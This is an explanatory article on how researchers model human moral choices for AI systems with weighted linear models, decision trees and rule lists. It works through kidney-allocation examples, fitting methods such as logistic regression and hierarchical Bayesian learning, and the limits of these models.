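# Linear and decision-tree models of human moral choices in AI systems

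## What does it mean to model a moral choice with weights or a decision tree?

A computational model of moral choice is a formula or set of rules that predicts, from the description of a dilemma, which option a given person or group would pick. Researchers in artificial intelligence build such models to let software that ranks patients or steers a car act on human moral preferences. They usually learn these preferences by asking people questions about hypothetical cases, which is called preference elicitation. An algorithm then looks for a model that reproduces the answers.

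Kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, was one of the problems that prompted this work. Algorithms were already doing the matching when *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) considered how to give such systems some capacity for moral judgment. One of its two proposals uses machine learning. Researchers list morally relevant features with help from philosophy and psychology, have people judge a set of dilemmas, and train a classifier on the judgments. Later work on driving dilemmas, food donations and hospital care follows much the same method.

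### From questions to a model

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes how to build a model of moral choices about kidney transplants. Researchers first ask people which properties of a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They then merge duplicates, clarify vague answers, add properties that ethicists have proposed, and put the edited list to new respondents. The items that survive become the model's features, which are recorded properties of an option, such as a patient's number of dependents. A property missing from the list cannot affect the result directly.

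So drawing up the list is already a moral decision, and sometimes a difficult one. In the preliminary surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report, almost everyone accepted urgency and time on the waiting list, and the vast majority rejected race, gender and wealth. Respondents disagreed about criminal records and dependents.

Researchers next ask people to make pairwise comparisons, which are choices between two options described by their features. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use these choices instead of asking people directly how much each feature counts, which would be quicker, because they say people seem to be better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much weight those features deserve in a conflict. For example, patient A may be ahead on one feature and patient B on two others, with the size of the gaps varying from question to question. Their website also let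 respondents flip a coin, which helps to show which differences a person regards as negligible. The number of possible comparisons grows exponentially with the number of features, so researchers show each respondent only a selection.

An algorithm fits a model to some of the answers, and researchers check the model against the answers they held back. The model is then applied to cases that no respondent saw.

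Because the algorithm cannot search all conceivable models, its designers first fix a model class, the set of models it may choose from, such as all linear models or all decision trees up to a certain size. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) formalize the task in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. A person has a response function, which gives the probability of choosing the first of two options. The algorithm is given the person's answers to a number of comparisons and picks the model in the class that predicts those answers with the least error. If no model in the class resembles the person's way of deciding, even the best one may represent it poorly, however many answers are collected.

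### Two patients, two models

Suppose one kidney is available. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from it, has 2 dependents and has waited 3 years. Patient B would gain 15 years, has no dependents and has waited 4.

A linear utility model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and prefers the option with the higher total. Take these weights:

score = 0.2 × life-years gained + 0.8 × dependents + 0.1 × years waited

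Patient A scores 2.0 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 3.9 and patient B scores 3.0 + 0 + 0.4 = 3.4, so A gets the kidney. The weights work as fixed exchange rates. For every patient, one dependent counts as much as four years of life or eight years on the waiting list.

A decision tree reaches a choice through a branching sequence of yes-or-no tests on the features. For example, a small tree might first test whether exactly one of the patients has dependents. If so, that patient gets the kidney. If not, the kidney goes to whoever gains more life-years. Patient A has dependents and B has none, so this tree also gives the kidney to A, after a single test.

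Both models choose A from this pair, so the choice doesn't show which model produced it. If A had only 1 dependent, A's score would drop to 3.1 while B's stayed at 3.4, and the linear model would switch to B. The tree would still choose A, because A would still be the only patient with dependents. The table adds another pair, in which both patients have dependents.

| Patient A (life-years, dependents, years waited) | Patient B | Linear scores, A and B | Linear choice | Tree choice |
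|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 3 | 15, 0, 4 | 3.9 and 3.4 | A | A |
| 10, 1, 3 | 15, 0, 4 | 3.1 and 3.4 | B | A |
| 10, 1, 3 | 9, 4, 4 | 3.1 and 5.4 | B | A |

The weights and the tree are different moral rules. Under the weights, dependents trade off against other factors at a fixed rate. B's advantages in life-years and waiting time come to 1.1 points in the first two rows, and it takes two dependents to outweigh them. Under the tree, having dependents when the other patient has none takes priority over everything else, so B could stand to gain forty years and would still lose to a patient with one child. The number of dependents, however, makes no difference. In the last row B has four and A has one, and the tree chooses A because of a single extra year of life. Someone who thinks that a parent of four has a much stronger claim than a parent of one should find that outcome wrong, and someone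 who thinks the number of children shouldn't matter should find the linear model wrong.

The two models differ in how they combine features. The linear model assumes additivity, meaning that each feature contributes to the total independently of the others. Only the differences between two patients matter, so having one dependent rather than none counts as much as having five rather than four. The tree contains a threshold rule, which depends only on whether a feature passes a cutoff (here, having any dependents). It also contains a feature interaction, meaning that the importance of one feature depends on the value of another. In this tree, life-years matter only when the test on dependents doesn't separate the patients.

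People are not perfectly consistent in their answers, so researchers often turn the difference between two scores into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model does this with the logistic function: the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). The difference of 0.5 in the first row gives A a probability of about 62 percent, and the difference of −0.3 in the second gives about 43 percent. This formula also lets an algorithm learn the weights from people's choices.

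### Predicting, describing and justifying

Someone who presents a linear or decision-tree model of moral choice may claim that it predicts which option a person will choose, describes how the person decides, or identifies the morally right option. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another.

The linear model above could match every answer from a respondent who decides exactly as the tree does. This would happen if the survey contained only pairs in which one patient has at least two dependents and the other has none, the gap in life-years never exceeds five, and the waiting times differ by at most a year. The model would also match the held-back answers, because they come from the same survey. It would still be a false description of the respondent, and a pair that includes a patient with one dependent and a five-year disadvantage could reveal the error.

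The missing property is called process fidelity, the degree to which a model reaches a choice by the steps the person used. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier assessments of these models mostly looked at whether human and machine reach the same judgment, and they argue that agreement in the process can matter even more. One of the twenty people they interviewed about kidney allocation worried that the machine might rank first something the participant would not. Fidelity does not guarantee accurate prediction, because a person can hold a clear rule but misapply it when tired, and a model of the rule will then get those answers wrong.

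A model that predicts moral judgments is even further from justifying them. If it perfectly predicts a prejudiced judge, its decisions will be prejudiced too. Conitzer and colleagues give the less obvious example that people judge the same dilemma differently depending on how it is worded or the order in which cases are presented. A system meant to predict human judgments has to reproduce this inconsistency, whereas one meant to make coherent judgments may have to avoid it.

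Few of the researchers claim outright that their models are morally correct. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg deny that their goal is an AI that tells people what is "really and truly moral or immoral". They want to predict what people would judge if they were informed, unconfused and impartial, and they regard this as evidence about morality, though not conclusive evidence. To make this prediction, they would vary how much respondents know and how many features they see at once, and then correct for the effects. This is more ambitious than matching survey answers, and they say they have not tested all of these corrections. There is also no agreed standard to check the result against. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, points out that logic, probability and strategic reasoning each have a mathematical framework that most people accept, and that moral reasoning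 has none.

### Why weights and trees

A fixed formula can miss a lot, and the usual defence of such simple models is that people can read them. Keswani and colleagues attribute the popularity of linear models and decision trees in moral applications partly to the prospect of checking the decisions, and Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, treat interpretability as a debugging tool for the people involved in a moral decision. In the example above, a hospital committee could decide that 0.8 is too much for a dependent and lower it, or notice that the tree never uses waiting time. A large neural network trained on the same answers has no single number that the committee could object to. Readability also matters to the patient who loses out, who may be owed a reason. But reading a model shows the committee only what the model does,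 not whether the respondents think that way, as Keswani and colleagues also stress.

Simple models also need few answers from people, which matters when each answer takes some thought. With three features, there are only three weights to estimate, and a small tree has only a few tests. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg attribute part of the saving to the hand-picked list of features. A system that started from free-text descriptions would have to learn which words matter, even for words like "the". Any model that starts from the short list avoids that work, including a neural network, but weights and small trees need fewer answers still because they leave so little to estimate.

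The choice of model also affects how easily an allocation algorithm can use the preferences. A kidney exchange has exponentially many possible sets of swaps, so a committee cannot compare them all; Conitzer concludes that the software needs some moral objective of its own while it searches. A weighted sum is convenient because it gives each patient a number, and an optimiser can add up the numbers for everyone who would receive a kidney. A tree like the one above is harder to use this way. It can order a waiting list or break ties, but it does not determine whether one high-ranked patient outweighs two lower-ranked ones.

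A weighted sum is convenient, but pairwise choices don't determine the overall level of its scores, so the designer has to set it. Adding 10 points to every patient's score would leave every pairwise choice unchanged, but it could change whether two transplants together score higher than one.

Hardly anyone in this literature thinks that simple models capture everything. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg themselves doubt that each moral consideration has a simple weight. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes one method in which a large language model predicts a user's choices with help from a linear model of that user's earlier comparisons. The language model receives the weights, the linear prediction and the margin between the options. Its instructions are to lean towards the linear prediction when the margin is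 large, and to override it when the user's own explanations point to a threshold or a strict priority, especially if the margin is small. This design assumes that the linear model gets average trade-offs right and misses the rest, but the wording of a prompt is not evidence of how often that assumption holds.

### Why automate any part of the decision

The case for automation depends largely on the conditions under which people have to decide. Some systems make too many decisions for people to review each one. Conitzer gives the example of whether to show a particular user a potentially sensitive advertisement, which is a small matter in each case but adds up over millions of users. As a safeguard, he proposes that people check a sample of the decisions, and check more often the more each decision matters.

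Another attraction is consistency. A policy fixed in advance applies the same rule to every patient, whether or not the doctor likes them. Auditors can test it on as many invented cases as they want, and nobody can bribe it. But it will also repeat any bias it has learned. Conitzer adds that letting people overrule the system brings back the discretion it was supposed to remove, while forbidding them to do so makes its mistakes more dangerous. He suggests a possible compromise, letting only a supermajority of human judges overrule it. He does not argue that the benefits outweigh the risks in any particular application. Vijayaraghavan and Badea also hope to reduce human inconsistency, but they avoid the word "automation" and want AI used only at the stages of a decision where people tend to err or have more data than they can take in.

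A transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg that he was called at 3 a.m. after a donor had died in a car crash, and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy and had no time to read the charts, and they presume that he liked some of his patients better than others. They imagine giving such a surgeon a model trained on his own judgments in hundreds of earlier comparisons, made when he was rested. He would still decide. If the model agreed with him, he could be more confident. If it disagreed, he would have a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there was time. The strength of that reason depends on how accurately the model represents his judgment in this sort of case. If he reasons like the tree and the software uses the weights, it will wrongly disagree with him about the patient with one dependent.

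## How are the weights of a linear model learned from people's choices?

The weights in the kidney example (0.2 for a year of life, 0.8 for a dependent and 0.1 for a year of waiting) are invented. A real system has to learn its weights from respondents who have only answered "A" or "B". To infer the weights from these answers, an algorithm needs some account of how weights could have produced them.

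The usual account is the random utility model. In this model, a respondent comparing two patients assigns each a value and picks the one with the higher value. Each value is a score based on the patient's features plus random noise that varies from question to question. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, and the statistician Kanazawa begins his history of its use in economics with work by Luce in 1959 and Marschak in 1960.

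The noise covers slips, moods and misread numbers, as well as any consideration the researchers left off the feature list. A respondent who chooses B for a good but unlisted reason therefore produces the same data as one who clicks B carelessly.

### From scores to probabilities

For the two patients, the model amounts to this:

value of A = score of A + noise in A's value

value of B = score of B + noise in B's value

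Patient A scored 3.9 and patient B 3.4, so the respondent chooses A unless the noise favours B by more than 0.5. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the noise.

Researchers most often assume a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. If a noise term G has this distribution, then e^(−G) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs on average once per unit of time. Adding a score s to the noise makes the event e^s times as frequent. A's value is the higher one exactly when A's event comes first, and the chance of that is A's rate divided by the two rates together:

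probability of A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Here the rates are e^3.9, about 49.4, and e^3.4, about 30.0. The chance of choosing A is 49.4 / 79.4, or 62 percent, the same as under the Bradley-Terry model. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(score of A) turns it into the Bradley-Terry formula. Because each score is a weighted sum, the difference between the scores is a weighted sum of the differences between the patients' features. Fitting the model therefore means running a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, on those feature differences.

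If the noise has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) instead, the model is called the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and fitting it is a probit regression. The probability of choosing A is then Φ(score of A − score of B), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) use this model for driving dilemmas in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They give the noise in each value a variance of one half, so that the difference between two values has a variance of 1.

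With that much noise, a score difference of 0.5 gives A a 69 percent chance. The logistic version gives 62 percent, mostly because it has more noise. Its noise difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8, and Gaussian noise of the same size would give 61 percent. So the shape of the noise hardly matters in this example, and researchers can choose it for convenience. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a guide to travel forecasting, attributes the preference for the Gumbel distribution to its computational advantages.

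A good fit does not confirm that people choose by comparing noisy values. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, remarked that researchers can use, or misuse, the logistic formula without any theory of choice behind it. Cousins and colleagues also point out that the Bradley-Terry model can be derived without assuming Gumbel noise.

### Learning from one answer, then another

To fit the weights, take the features of the chosen patient minus those of the rejected one, and call this list of differences d. The weighted sum of the differences, w·d, is the chosen patient's lead in score. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that a respondent with those weights would have given all the recorded answers. Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so algorithms work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over the answers:

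log-likelihood = sum of log [1 / (1 + e^−(w·d))]

The algorithm looks for the weights that maximize this sum. Any local maximum of the sum is also its global maximum, so the algorithm can start from any weights and keep adjusting them to increase the sum. The Gaussian version has the same property, which made it practical for Noothigattu and colleagues to fit separate weights for each of 1.3 million people.

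Each step uphill has a simple form. If p is the probability that the current weights gave to the respondent's answer, the new weights are:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × (1 − p) × d

The learning rate is a small number that the designer picks. The less likely an answer was under the current weights, the more it changes them, so an answer predicted with near certainty changes them very little.

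In this example, all three weights start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and the respondent chooses patient A. Compared with B, A would gain 5 fewer years of life, has 2 more dependents and has waited 1 year less, so d is (−5, +2, −1). With zero weights, both patients score zero, so p is 0.5. The step is 0.1 × 0.5 × (−5, +2, −1), which moves the weights to (−0.25, +0.10, −0.05).

These weights fit the answer much better than before, giving A an 82 percent chance of being chosen. But they also count every extra year of life against a patient, which is absurd. The respondent chose A even though A was behind on life-years and waiting time, and a single answer doesn't show which differences the respondent favoured and which they accepted. The algorithm changed the weight on life-years the most only because 5 is the biggest number in the list.

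Suppose the two patients in the next pair have the same number of dependents and the same waiting time, and the respondent chooses the one who would gain 15 years over the one who would gain 10. Under the weights so far, that choice had a probability of only 22 percent, so the correction is large.

| | Life-years | Dependents | Years waited | Chance of A in the original pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
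| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| After the original pair | −0.25 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 82% |
| After the second pair | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 39% |

The weight on life-years now has a sensible sign, but the model again predicts the wrong choice in the original pair. The algorithm therefore has to revisit that answer, and it cycles through all the answers until further steps bring no real improvement.

With only these two answers, the fitting would never finish. Weights such as 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 fit both answers, but multiplying them by ten improves the fit by pushing both probabilities closer to 100 percent, and multiplying them by a hundred improves it further. The same thing happens with any real respondent whose few answers all agree with some set of weights. Researchers prevent this by penalising large weights or by starting from a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any answers,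 about which weights are plausible.

### Which questions, and how many

More answers help determine each weight only if the features don't always change together. Suppose that in every pair, each extra dependent came with exactly one year less on the waiting list. A respondent who gives 0.8 to a dependent and 0.1 to a year of waiting would then make the same choices as one who gives 0.7 to a dependent and ignores waiting, so no number of such questions could tell them apart.

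Noothigattu and colleagues used artificial voters to test how many varied comparisons are enough to learn a voter's weights. They generated 20 voters with known weights on 10 features, simulated their answers to random comparisons with Gaussian noise, and estimated the weights from those answers. The estimated weights led to the same group decision among five options as the true weights in 84.3 percent of cases when each voter had answered 30 comparisons, and in 92.4 percent after 100. With 20 features, the figures were 74.6 and 88.2 percent.

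These figures come from favourable conditions, since the voters really did decide by adding up weights. They also make the individual models look more accurate than they are, because one voter's errors can cancel another's in a group decision. When the researchers doubled the number of voters to 40, agreement after 30 comparisons rose to 89.3 percent, although each voter answered no more questions than before.

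Researchers can ask fewer questions by using active learning, in which software uses the answers so far to choose the next question likely to be most informative. If the answers show that a respondent values one dependent at between two and six years of life, a pair that sets one dependent against four years will halve that range whichever way the respondent answers. A pair that sets one dependent against fifteen years would add almost nothing. But a question that helps estimate a weight may be useless for testing whether the respondent uses weights at all. Active learning also tends to produce questions where the two options seem nearly equal to the respondent, and people's answers to these are the least reliable.

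### What the weights mean

Each exchange rate in the kidney example is a ratio of two weights. One dependent counts as much as four years of life because 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. These ratios are probably the most useful information in a fitted linear model.

The sizes of the weights are much harder to interpret. Suppose a second respondent's fitted weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05, half those in the example. Her exchange rates are the same, but the model gives her a 56 percent chance of choosing A, compared with 62 percent under the original weights. She may care half as much about everything, or she may care just as much but answer less consistently. Researchers can't tell which from her choices, because doubling both the weights and the noise would leave every probability unchanged. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that the data identify only the product of each weight and a scale parameter,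 which shrinks as the noise grows. If the noise grew without limit, every option would become equally likely, whatever the respondent valued. Researchers usually set the scale to 1 and then ignore it.

For this reason, Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025), a set of course slides, warns against comparing estimated weights across studies. If one survey finds a weight of 0.8 on dependents and another finds 0.4, people in the second survey may simply have been more distracted. Exchange rates are safer to compare because they are ratios of weights, so the scale of the noise cancels out.

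The same ambiguity affects any average of people's weights. A consistent respondent gets larger weights and so has more influence on the average. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, scale each person's weights to the same overall magnitude, because multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number leaves their rankings unchanged. This removes the extra influence of consistent respondents, but it is a decision about how much each person should count, and the answers provide no evidence for or against it.

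The probabilities reflect how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much moral value each option has. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, other things being equal, this does not mean the young patient's value to society is nine times as great. If everyone agreed that the younger patient had a very slightly better claim, and nobody ever chose by mistake, the figure would be 100 percent.

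The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a more important feature. Here the weight is 0.8 per dependent and 0.2 per year of life. If the researchers had recorded life in decades, its weight would be 2, and every prediction would be the same. A feature's effect on a choice also depends on how much the feature varies. In a survey where patients differ by up to 20 life-years and up to 3 dependents, life-years can move the score difference by 4 points and dependents by only 2.4.

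One remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the survey, so that each weight describes the effect of a typical difference in that feature. But the researchers decided what is typical when they made up the patients. If they doubled the spread of life-years, the standardised weight on life-years would double too, even if respondents' preferences stayed the same.

Rescaling helps the algorithm. If the first step above had used months instead of years, the difference in life gained would have been −60 and the weight would have changed to −3 per month. That equals −36 per year, which is 144 times as strong as −0.25 per year.

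### Learning from people who answer few questions

Most respondents will not answer a hundred questions about life-and-death dilemmas. A session on Moral Machine, a website that asks what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do, has 13 dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their average of about 14 comparisons per person may be too few for accurate individual models with 23 features.

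*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to get round this problem. The website describes each outcome with 24 entries, which cover characters, such as an old man or a female doctor, and circumstances, such as crossing on a red light. To reduce what the algorithm had to learn, Kim and colleagues translated these entries into 18 more abstract dimensions, including "old", "female" and "doctor". From a choice that involves a female doctor, the algorithm can then infer something about the respondent's attitude to doctors and to women in general. A linear utility model with the logistic rule gives the probability that the respondent wants the car to swerve.

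Even 18 weights are too many to estimate from a dozen answers, so the second part of Kim and colleagues' method is hierarchical Bayesian learning. Bayesian learning starts from a prior over possible weights and revises it with each answer. In the hierarchical version, the algorithm learns the prior from other people's answers. Kim and colleagues assume that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution for their group, such as a country, and they estimate the group's distribution and everyone's individual weights together.

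A simplified calculation with a single weight illustrates the method. Suppose that the average weight on dependents in a group is 0.8, with a variance of 0.04 between people. One respondent's few answers give a very rough estimate of 0.2, with a variance of 0.16. The method averages the two figures in proportion to their precision (one divided by the variance). The group average has a precision of 25 and the respondent's estimate has a precision of 6.25, so the combined figure is 0.68. If the respondent gave about sixteen times as many answers and the estimate stayed at 0.2, its variance would fall to 0.01 and the combined figure would be 0.32.

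This is a sensible statistical method that will improve most people's models, but it works less well for someone with an unusual moral view. Until this respondent has answered many questions, the model will attribute to them a concern for dependents that they mostly lack, because other members of their group have it. The researchers choose how to group people.

The group distribution also includes correlations between weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that a culture that values infants highly probably values pregnancy highly too. If so, a respondent's answer about a baby changes the estimate of how they would treat a pregnant woman, even if they never saw a pregnant woman in the survey.

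Kim and colleagues tested the method on the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly selected respondents. They took samples of 4 to 128 respondents, trained the model on eight answers from each person, and predicted the other five. They compared their model with three simpler ones. The first used a shared weight for each character, the second used shared weights on the abstract dimensions, and the third gave each person separate weights with no link to a group.

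Their model's accuracy rose steadily as they added respondents. The model that estimated each person's weights separately did not improve, since one person's answers could not affect another's estimate. They report that the abstract dimensions, the individual weights and the link to the group each improved the model. Noothigattu and colleagues accept the result as a way to ease the problem of having too few answers from each person in their own work.

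All four models add up weighted features, though, so comparing them can't show whether people do. Both sets of answers also came from the same website, and Kim and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether weights learned from answers about car crashes apply to other moral problems.

Kim and colleagues also compared response times with the model's probabilities, using 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States and excluding any that took longer than two minutes. People answered more quickly when the probability was further from 50 percent. Kim and colleagues regard this as evidence that the model represents how people resolve dilemmas. The evidence is weak, because close cases are hard under almost any way of deciding. A respondent who followed a decision tree might hesitate over many of the same pairs.

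Ge and colleagues prove that, for linear models, one answer per person is enough to identify a group's average weights but not the spread around that average, while two answers per person are enough to identify the entire distribution. The proof assumes a large population and researchers who can pose any comparison. With one answer each, researchers can see that half the group favours parents and half favours the patient who has waited longest, but not whether these are the same people. A second answer from everyone shows which opinions go together, though researchers still learn very little about any one person from two answers.

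### What the method assumes

The algorithm returns weights for any set of answers, even answers from people who don't weigh factors against each other when they choose. The weights therefore represent someone's moral preferences only if several conditions hold.

The model needs the right features. If respondents picture patients with dependents as young, and the survey doesn't mention age, then the weight on dependents will partly reflect their feelings about youth. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine's features include gender and profession, which arguably should not decide who lives, and leave out the probability and severity of harm.

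Additivity and linearity must also hold. Linearity means that every additional dependent adds the same amount. Cousins and colleagues treat the two requirements as separate, and a model can meet one without the other. For example, a model that adds 0.8 for the first dependent and 0.2 for each one after that is additive but not linear. Researchers can fix a linear model by adding a feature for "has any dependents", or for a particular combination of features, if they think of it beforehand. Interviews and experiments give reason to doubt that people's moral choices are additive.

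The method also fits one set of weights to all of a person's answers, which assumes that their preferences don't change as they answer. If a respondent decides halfway through that dependents shouldn't matter, the fitted weight will fall somewhere between their old and new views and describe neither. People do sometimes answer a repeated question differently, and the model treats all such changes as noise.

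That noise must be independent between patients and between questions, which TFResource lists among the assumptions behind the logistic model. Someone who misreads "years waited" as "years left to wait" will make the same mistake in every question, and the algorithm will count forty repetitions as forty separate pieces of evidence. The standard models also assume that the noise is equally large for every pair, although a comparison with many conflicting features is presumably harder to get right than one where the patients differ on a single feature.

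Finally, the respondent has to choose one patient in every question, because neither the Bradley-Terry nor the Thurstone-Mosteller model has an outcome for "these two have an equal claim" or "nobody should choose on this basis". If a survey allows a coin flip, researchers must either drop those answers or count each as half a vote for each patient. If it doesn't, a respondent who sees no difference between the patients and one who is torn between two strong claims will both pick each patient about half the time, so the model will assign both respondents a score difference of about zero.

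## How do decision trees and rule lists represent a moral choice?

A designer can write a decision tree without collecting people's answers, because a tree consists of questions and needs no numerical weights. Bendel (2016) proposes a method for this in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*. He uses "simple moral machine" to mean one that follows a few rules in standard situations. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that stops for small animals and a photo drone that avoids taking pictures of people.

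In Bendel's method, the designer first defines the machine's task, goal and available actions, then writes the tree's questions. The machine must be able to answer each question with yes or no using its sensors, and he thinks a designer can manage 10 to 20 questions. His main example is a self-driving car that has to decide whether to brake. The tree first tests whether there is an object in the lane less than 40 metres ahead. If the object is a human, the car makes an emergency stop. If it is an animal, the car avoids larger animals and takes special care with rare species, but doesn't brake for insects or molluscs. For any other object, the response depends on its size.

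The annotations are comments that record the assumptions behind the questions they are attached to. Bendel requires moral assumptions and allows others, such as those about cost or safety. The exemption for insects is partly economic, since a car that braked for every insect might not move at all in summer. The annotations let a critic of the exemption see which assumption to dispute, but Bendel doesn't require the recorded reasons to be convincing or widely shared.

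His car also never has to choose between two people, because he expects almost every such choice to be a dilemma. He concedes that even for animals, a list of measurable facts leaves something out. Many people would rather drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten, and neither size nor rarity explains why.

A tree like this contains only the designer's moral judgments. If the tree is supposed to represent other people's judgments, an algorithm has to build it from their answers.

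### Growing a tree from answers

Suppose a respondent has made 10 comparisons between kidney patients, choosing patient A in 6 and patient B in 4. The algorithm looks for the yes-or-no test that best separates the choices of A from the choices of B. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group of answers is, equals one minus the sum of the squared shares of each answer. For all 10 answers it is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, which is the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement would differ. A unanimous group has an impurity of zero.

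The algorithm tries out each available test and averages the impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by their size:

| Test | Choices of A and B if yes | Choices of A and B if no | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has more dependents | 5 and 0 | 1 and 4 | 0.16 |
| A gains more life-years | 4 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.40 |

The test on dependents produces one group with an impurity of 0 and another with 0.32, for an average of 0.16. The test on life-years produces groups with impurities of 0.32 and 0.48, so its average is higher. The algorithm therefore puts the test on dependents at the top of the tree and repeats the search within each group.

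The first group needs no further splitting, because the respondent chose A every time. In the other group, the respondent chose A once and B four times. Suppose a test on life-years now separates off three comparisons in which the respondent always chose B. In the remaining two, the respondent chose A once and B once. These two comparisons almost certainly differ in some other way, perhaps by a year on the waiting list, and a test on that difference would separate them. The tree would then contain a rule about waiting time based on two answers, one of which may have been a mistake. This is overfitting, in which a model reproduces accidents in the answers and so predicts new answers less well.

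Researchers limit overfitting by restricting the tree's depth, the number of tests it can apply before it reaches a choice. They can also forbid groups below a certain size, or grow a large tree and cut off any branch that doesn't improve predictions on held-back answers. With a depth limit of two, the tree above would stop at the evenly divided pair and give each patient a 50 percent chance. A limit that is too strict will remove real rules along with accidental ones.

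Decision trees need many answers because each test splits the answers into smaller groups. A tree three tests deep can have eight endpoints, so 40 answers would leave an average of five at each, whereas a linear model uses all 40 to estimate every weight.

Small samples also make the order of the tests unreliable. In this example, the respondent chose A in both of the comparisons where A has more dependents but doesn't gain more life-years. If the respondent had chosen B in one of them, the dependents and life-years tests would have tied at 0.32. If the respondent had chosen B in both, life-years would have scored 0.16 and dependents 0.40, which would have put life-years at the top. The groups below would also have changed, and possibly every later test. A hospital committee that reads the first tree would conclude that this respondent puts families first, but it would have concluded the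 opposite if those two answers had been different.

One common solution is a random forest, which grows many trees on random samples of the answers and combines their predictions by majority vote. It is more stable than a single tree, but nobody can read hundreds of trees at once, so it loses much of the advantage of using a tree.

### When the order of the patients matters

Trees have another problem that arises only when they choose between two options. The result can depend on the order in which the options are listed. Suppose a tree with a single test gives a kidney to patient A if A has more dependents than patient B, and otherwise gives it to B. If both patients have one child, B gets the kidney. If a clerk enters the same two patients in the opposite order, the other patient gets it.

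A linear model fitted to feature differences favours the same patient regardless of the order in which the two are listed, as long as it has no constant term that favours one position. Swapping the patients reverses the sign of every difference, so a 62 percent chance of choosing A becomes 38 percent, and the patient who moved from A to B keeps the 62 percent chance.

The easiest remedy is to enter every comparison in the training data twice, the second time with the patients swapped and the answer reversed. This stops the algorithm from learning that a respondent tends to click on the left. It doesn't guarantee consistency, because the single test above would still have to put equal pairs on one side or the other. Researchers who do this also have to keep both copies together when they set answers aside for checking, or they will test the tree on mirror images of answers it has already fitted.

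A stronger remedy is to run the tree in both orders and average the results. If the tree gives a patient an 80 percent chance of being chosen when listed first and a 40 percent chance when listed second, the average is 60 percent. This makes the model consistent, but a reader has to follow two paths through the tree to understand one decision. Designers can also use only tests that treat the patients alike. For example, if exactly one patient has dependents, the tree chooses that patient. Or they can use a tree to score each patient separately and compare the scores. The order then makes no difference, but a small tree has few possible scores and will produce many ties.

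Even a tree that passes the swapping test may fail to rank three patients. Suppose a rule gives the kidney to whoever gains more life-years if the gap is at least five years, and otherwise to whoever has more dependents. Patient X would gain 10 years and has 2 dependents, Y would gain 13 and has 1, and Z would gain 16 and has none. X beats Y and Y beats Z, both on dependents, but Z beats X on life-years. No ranking of the three patients is consistent with all three results. A linear model cannot produce such a cycle, because it gives each patient one number.

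### Rule lists and ethicists' verdicts

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that software checks in order, stopping at the first one that applies. It is a decision tree with a single long branch, except that one rule may combine several features, as in "if the patient has dependents and has waited more than five years, give high priority".

*Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2015) adds the requirement that the probability of the outcome never rises from one rule to the next. If the outcome is that respondents consider a patient a high priority, the top rule describes the patients with the strongest claims, and software can rank patients by the first rule that applies to each. The format doesn't suit some natural ways of reasoning, such as beginning by excluding anyone who is unlikely to survive the operation. That rule identifies the patients with the lowest priority, so it can't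 come first in a falling list, and the designer has to write the exclusion into the other rules.

Rules can also come from experts' verdicts on particular cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a program that builds an ethical principle through a dialogue with ethicists. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The ethicists describe cases in terms of the duties at stake, such as preventing harm or respecting a person's autonomy, and judge which of two actions is preferable. The program looks for a principle that is complete, meaning it covers every case in which the ethicists preferred an action, and consistent, meaning it covers none in which they rejected it. An invented example for a care robot is to prefer an action if it prevents much more harm than the alternative, or if it prevents at least as much harm and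 respects autonomy more.

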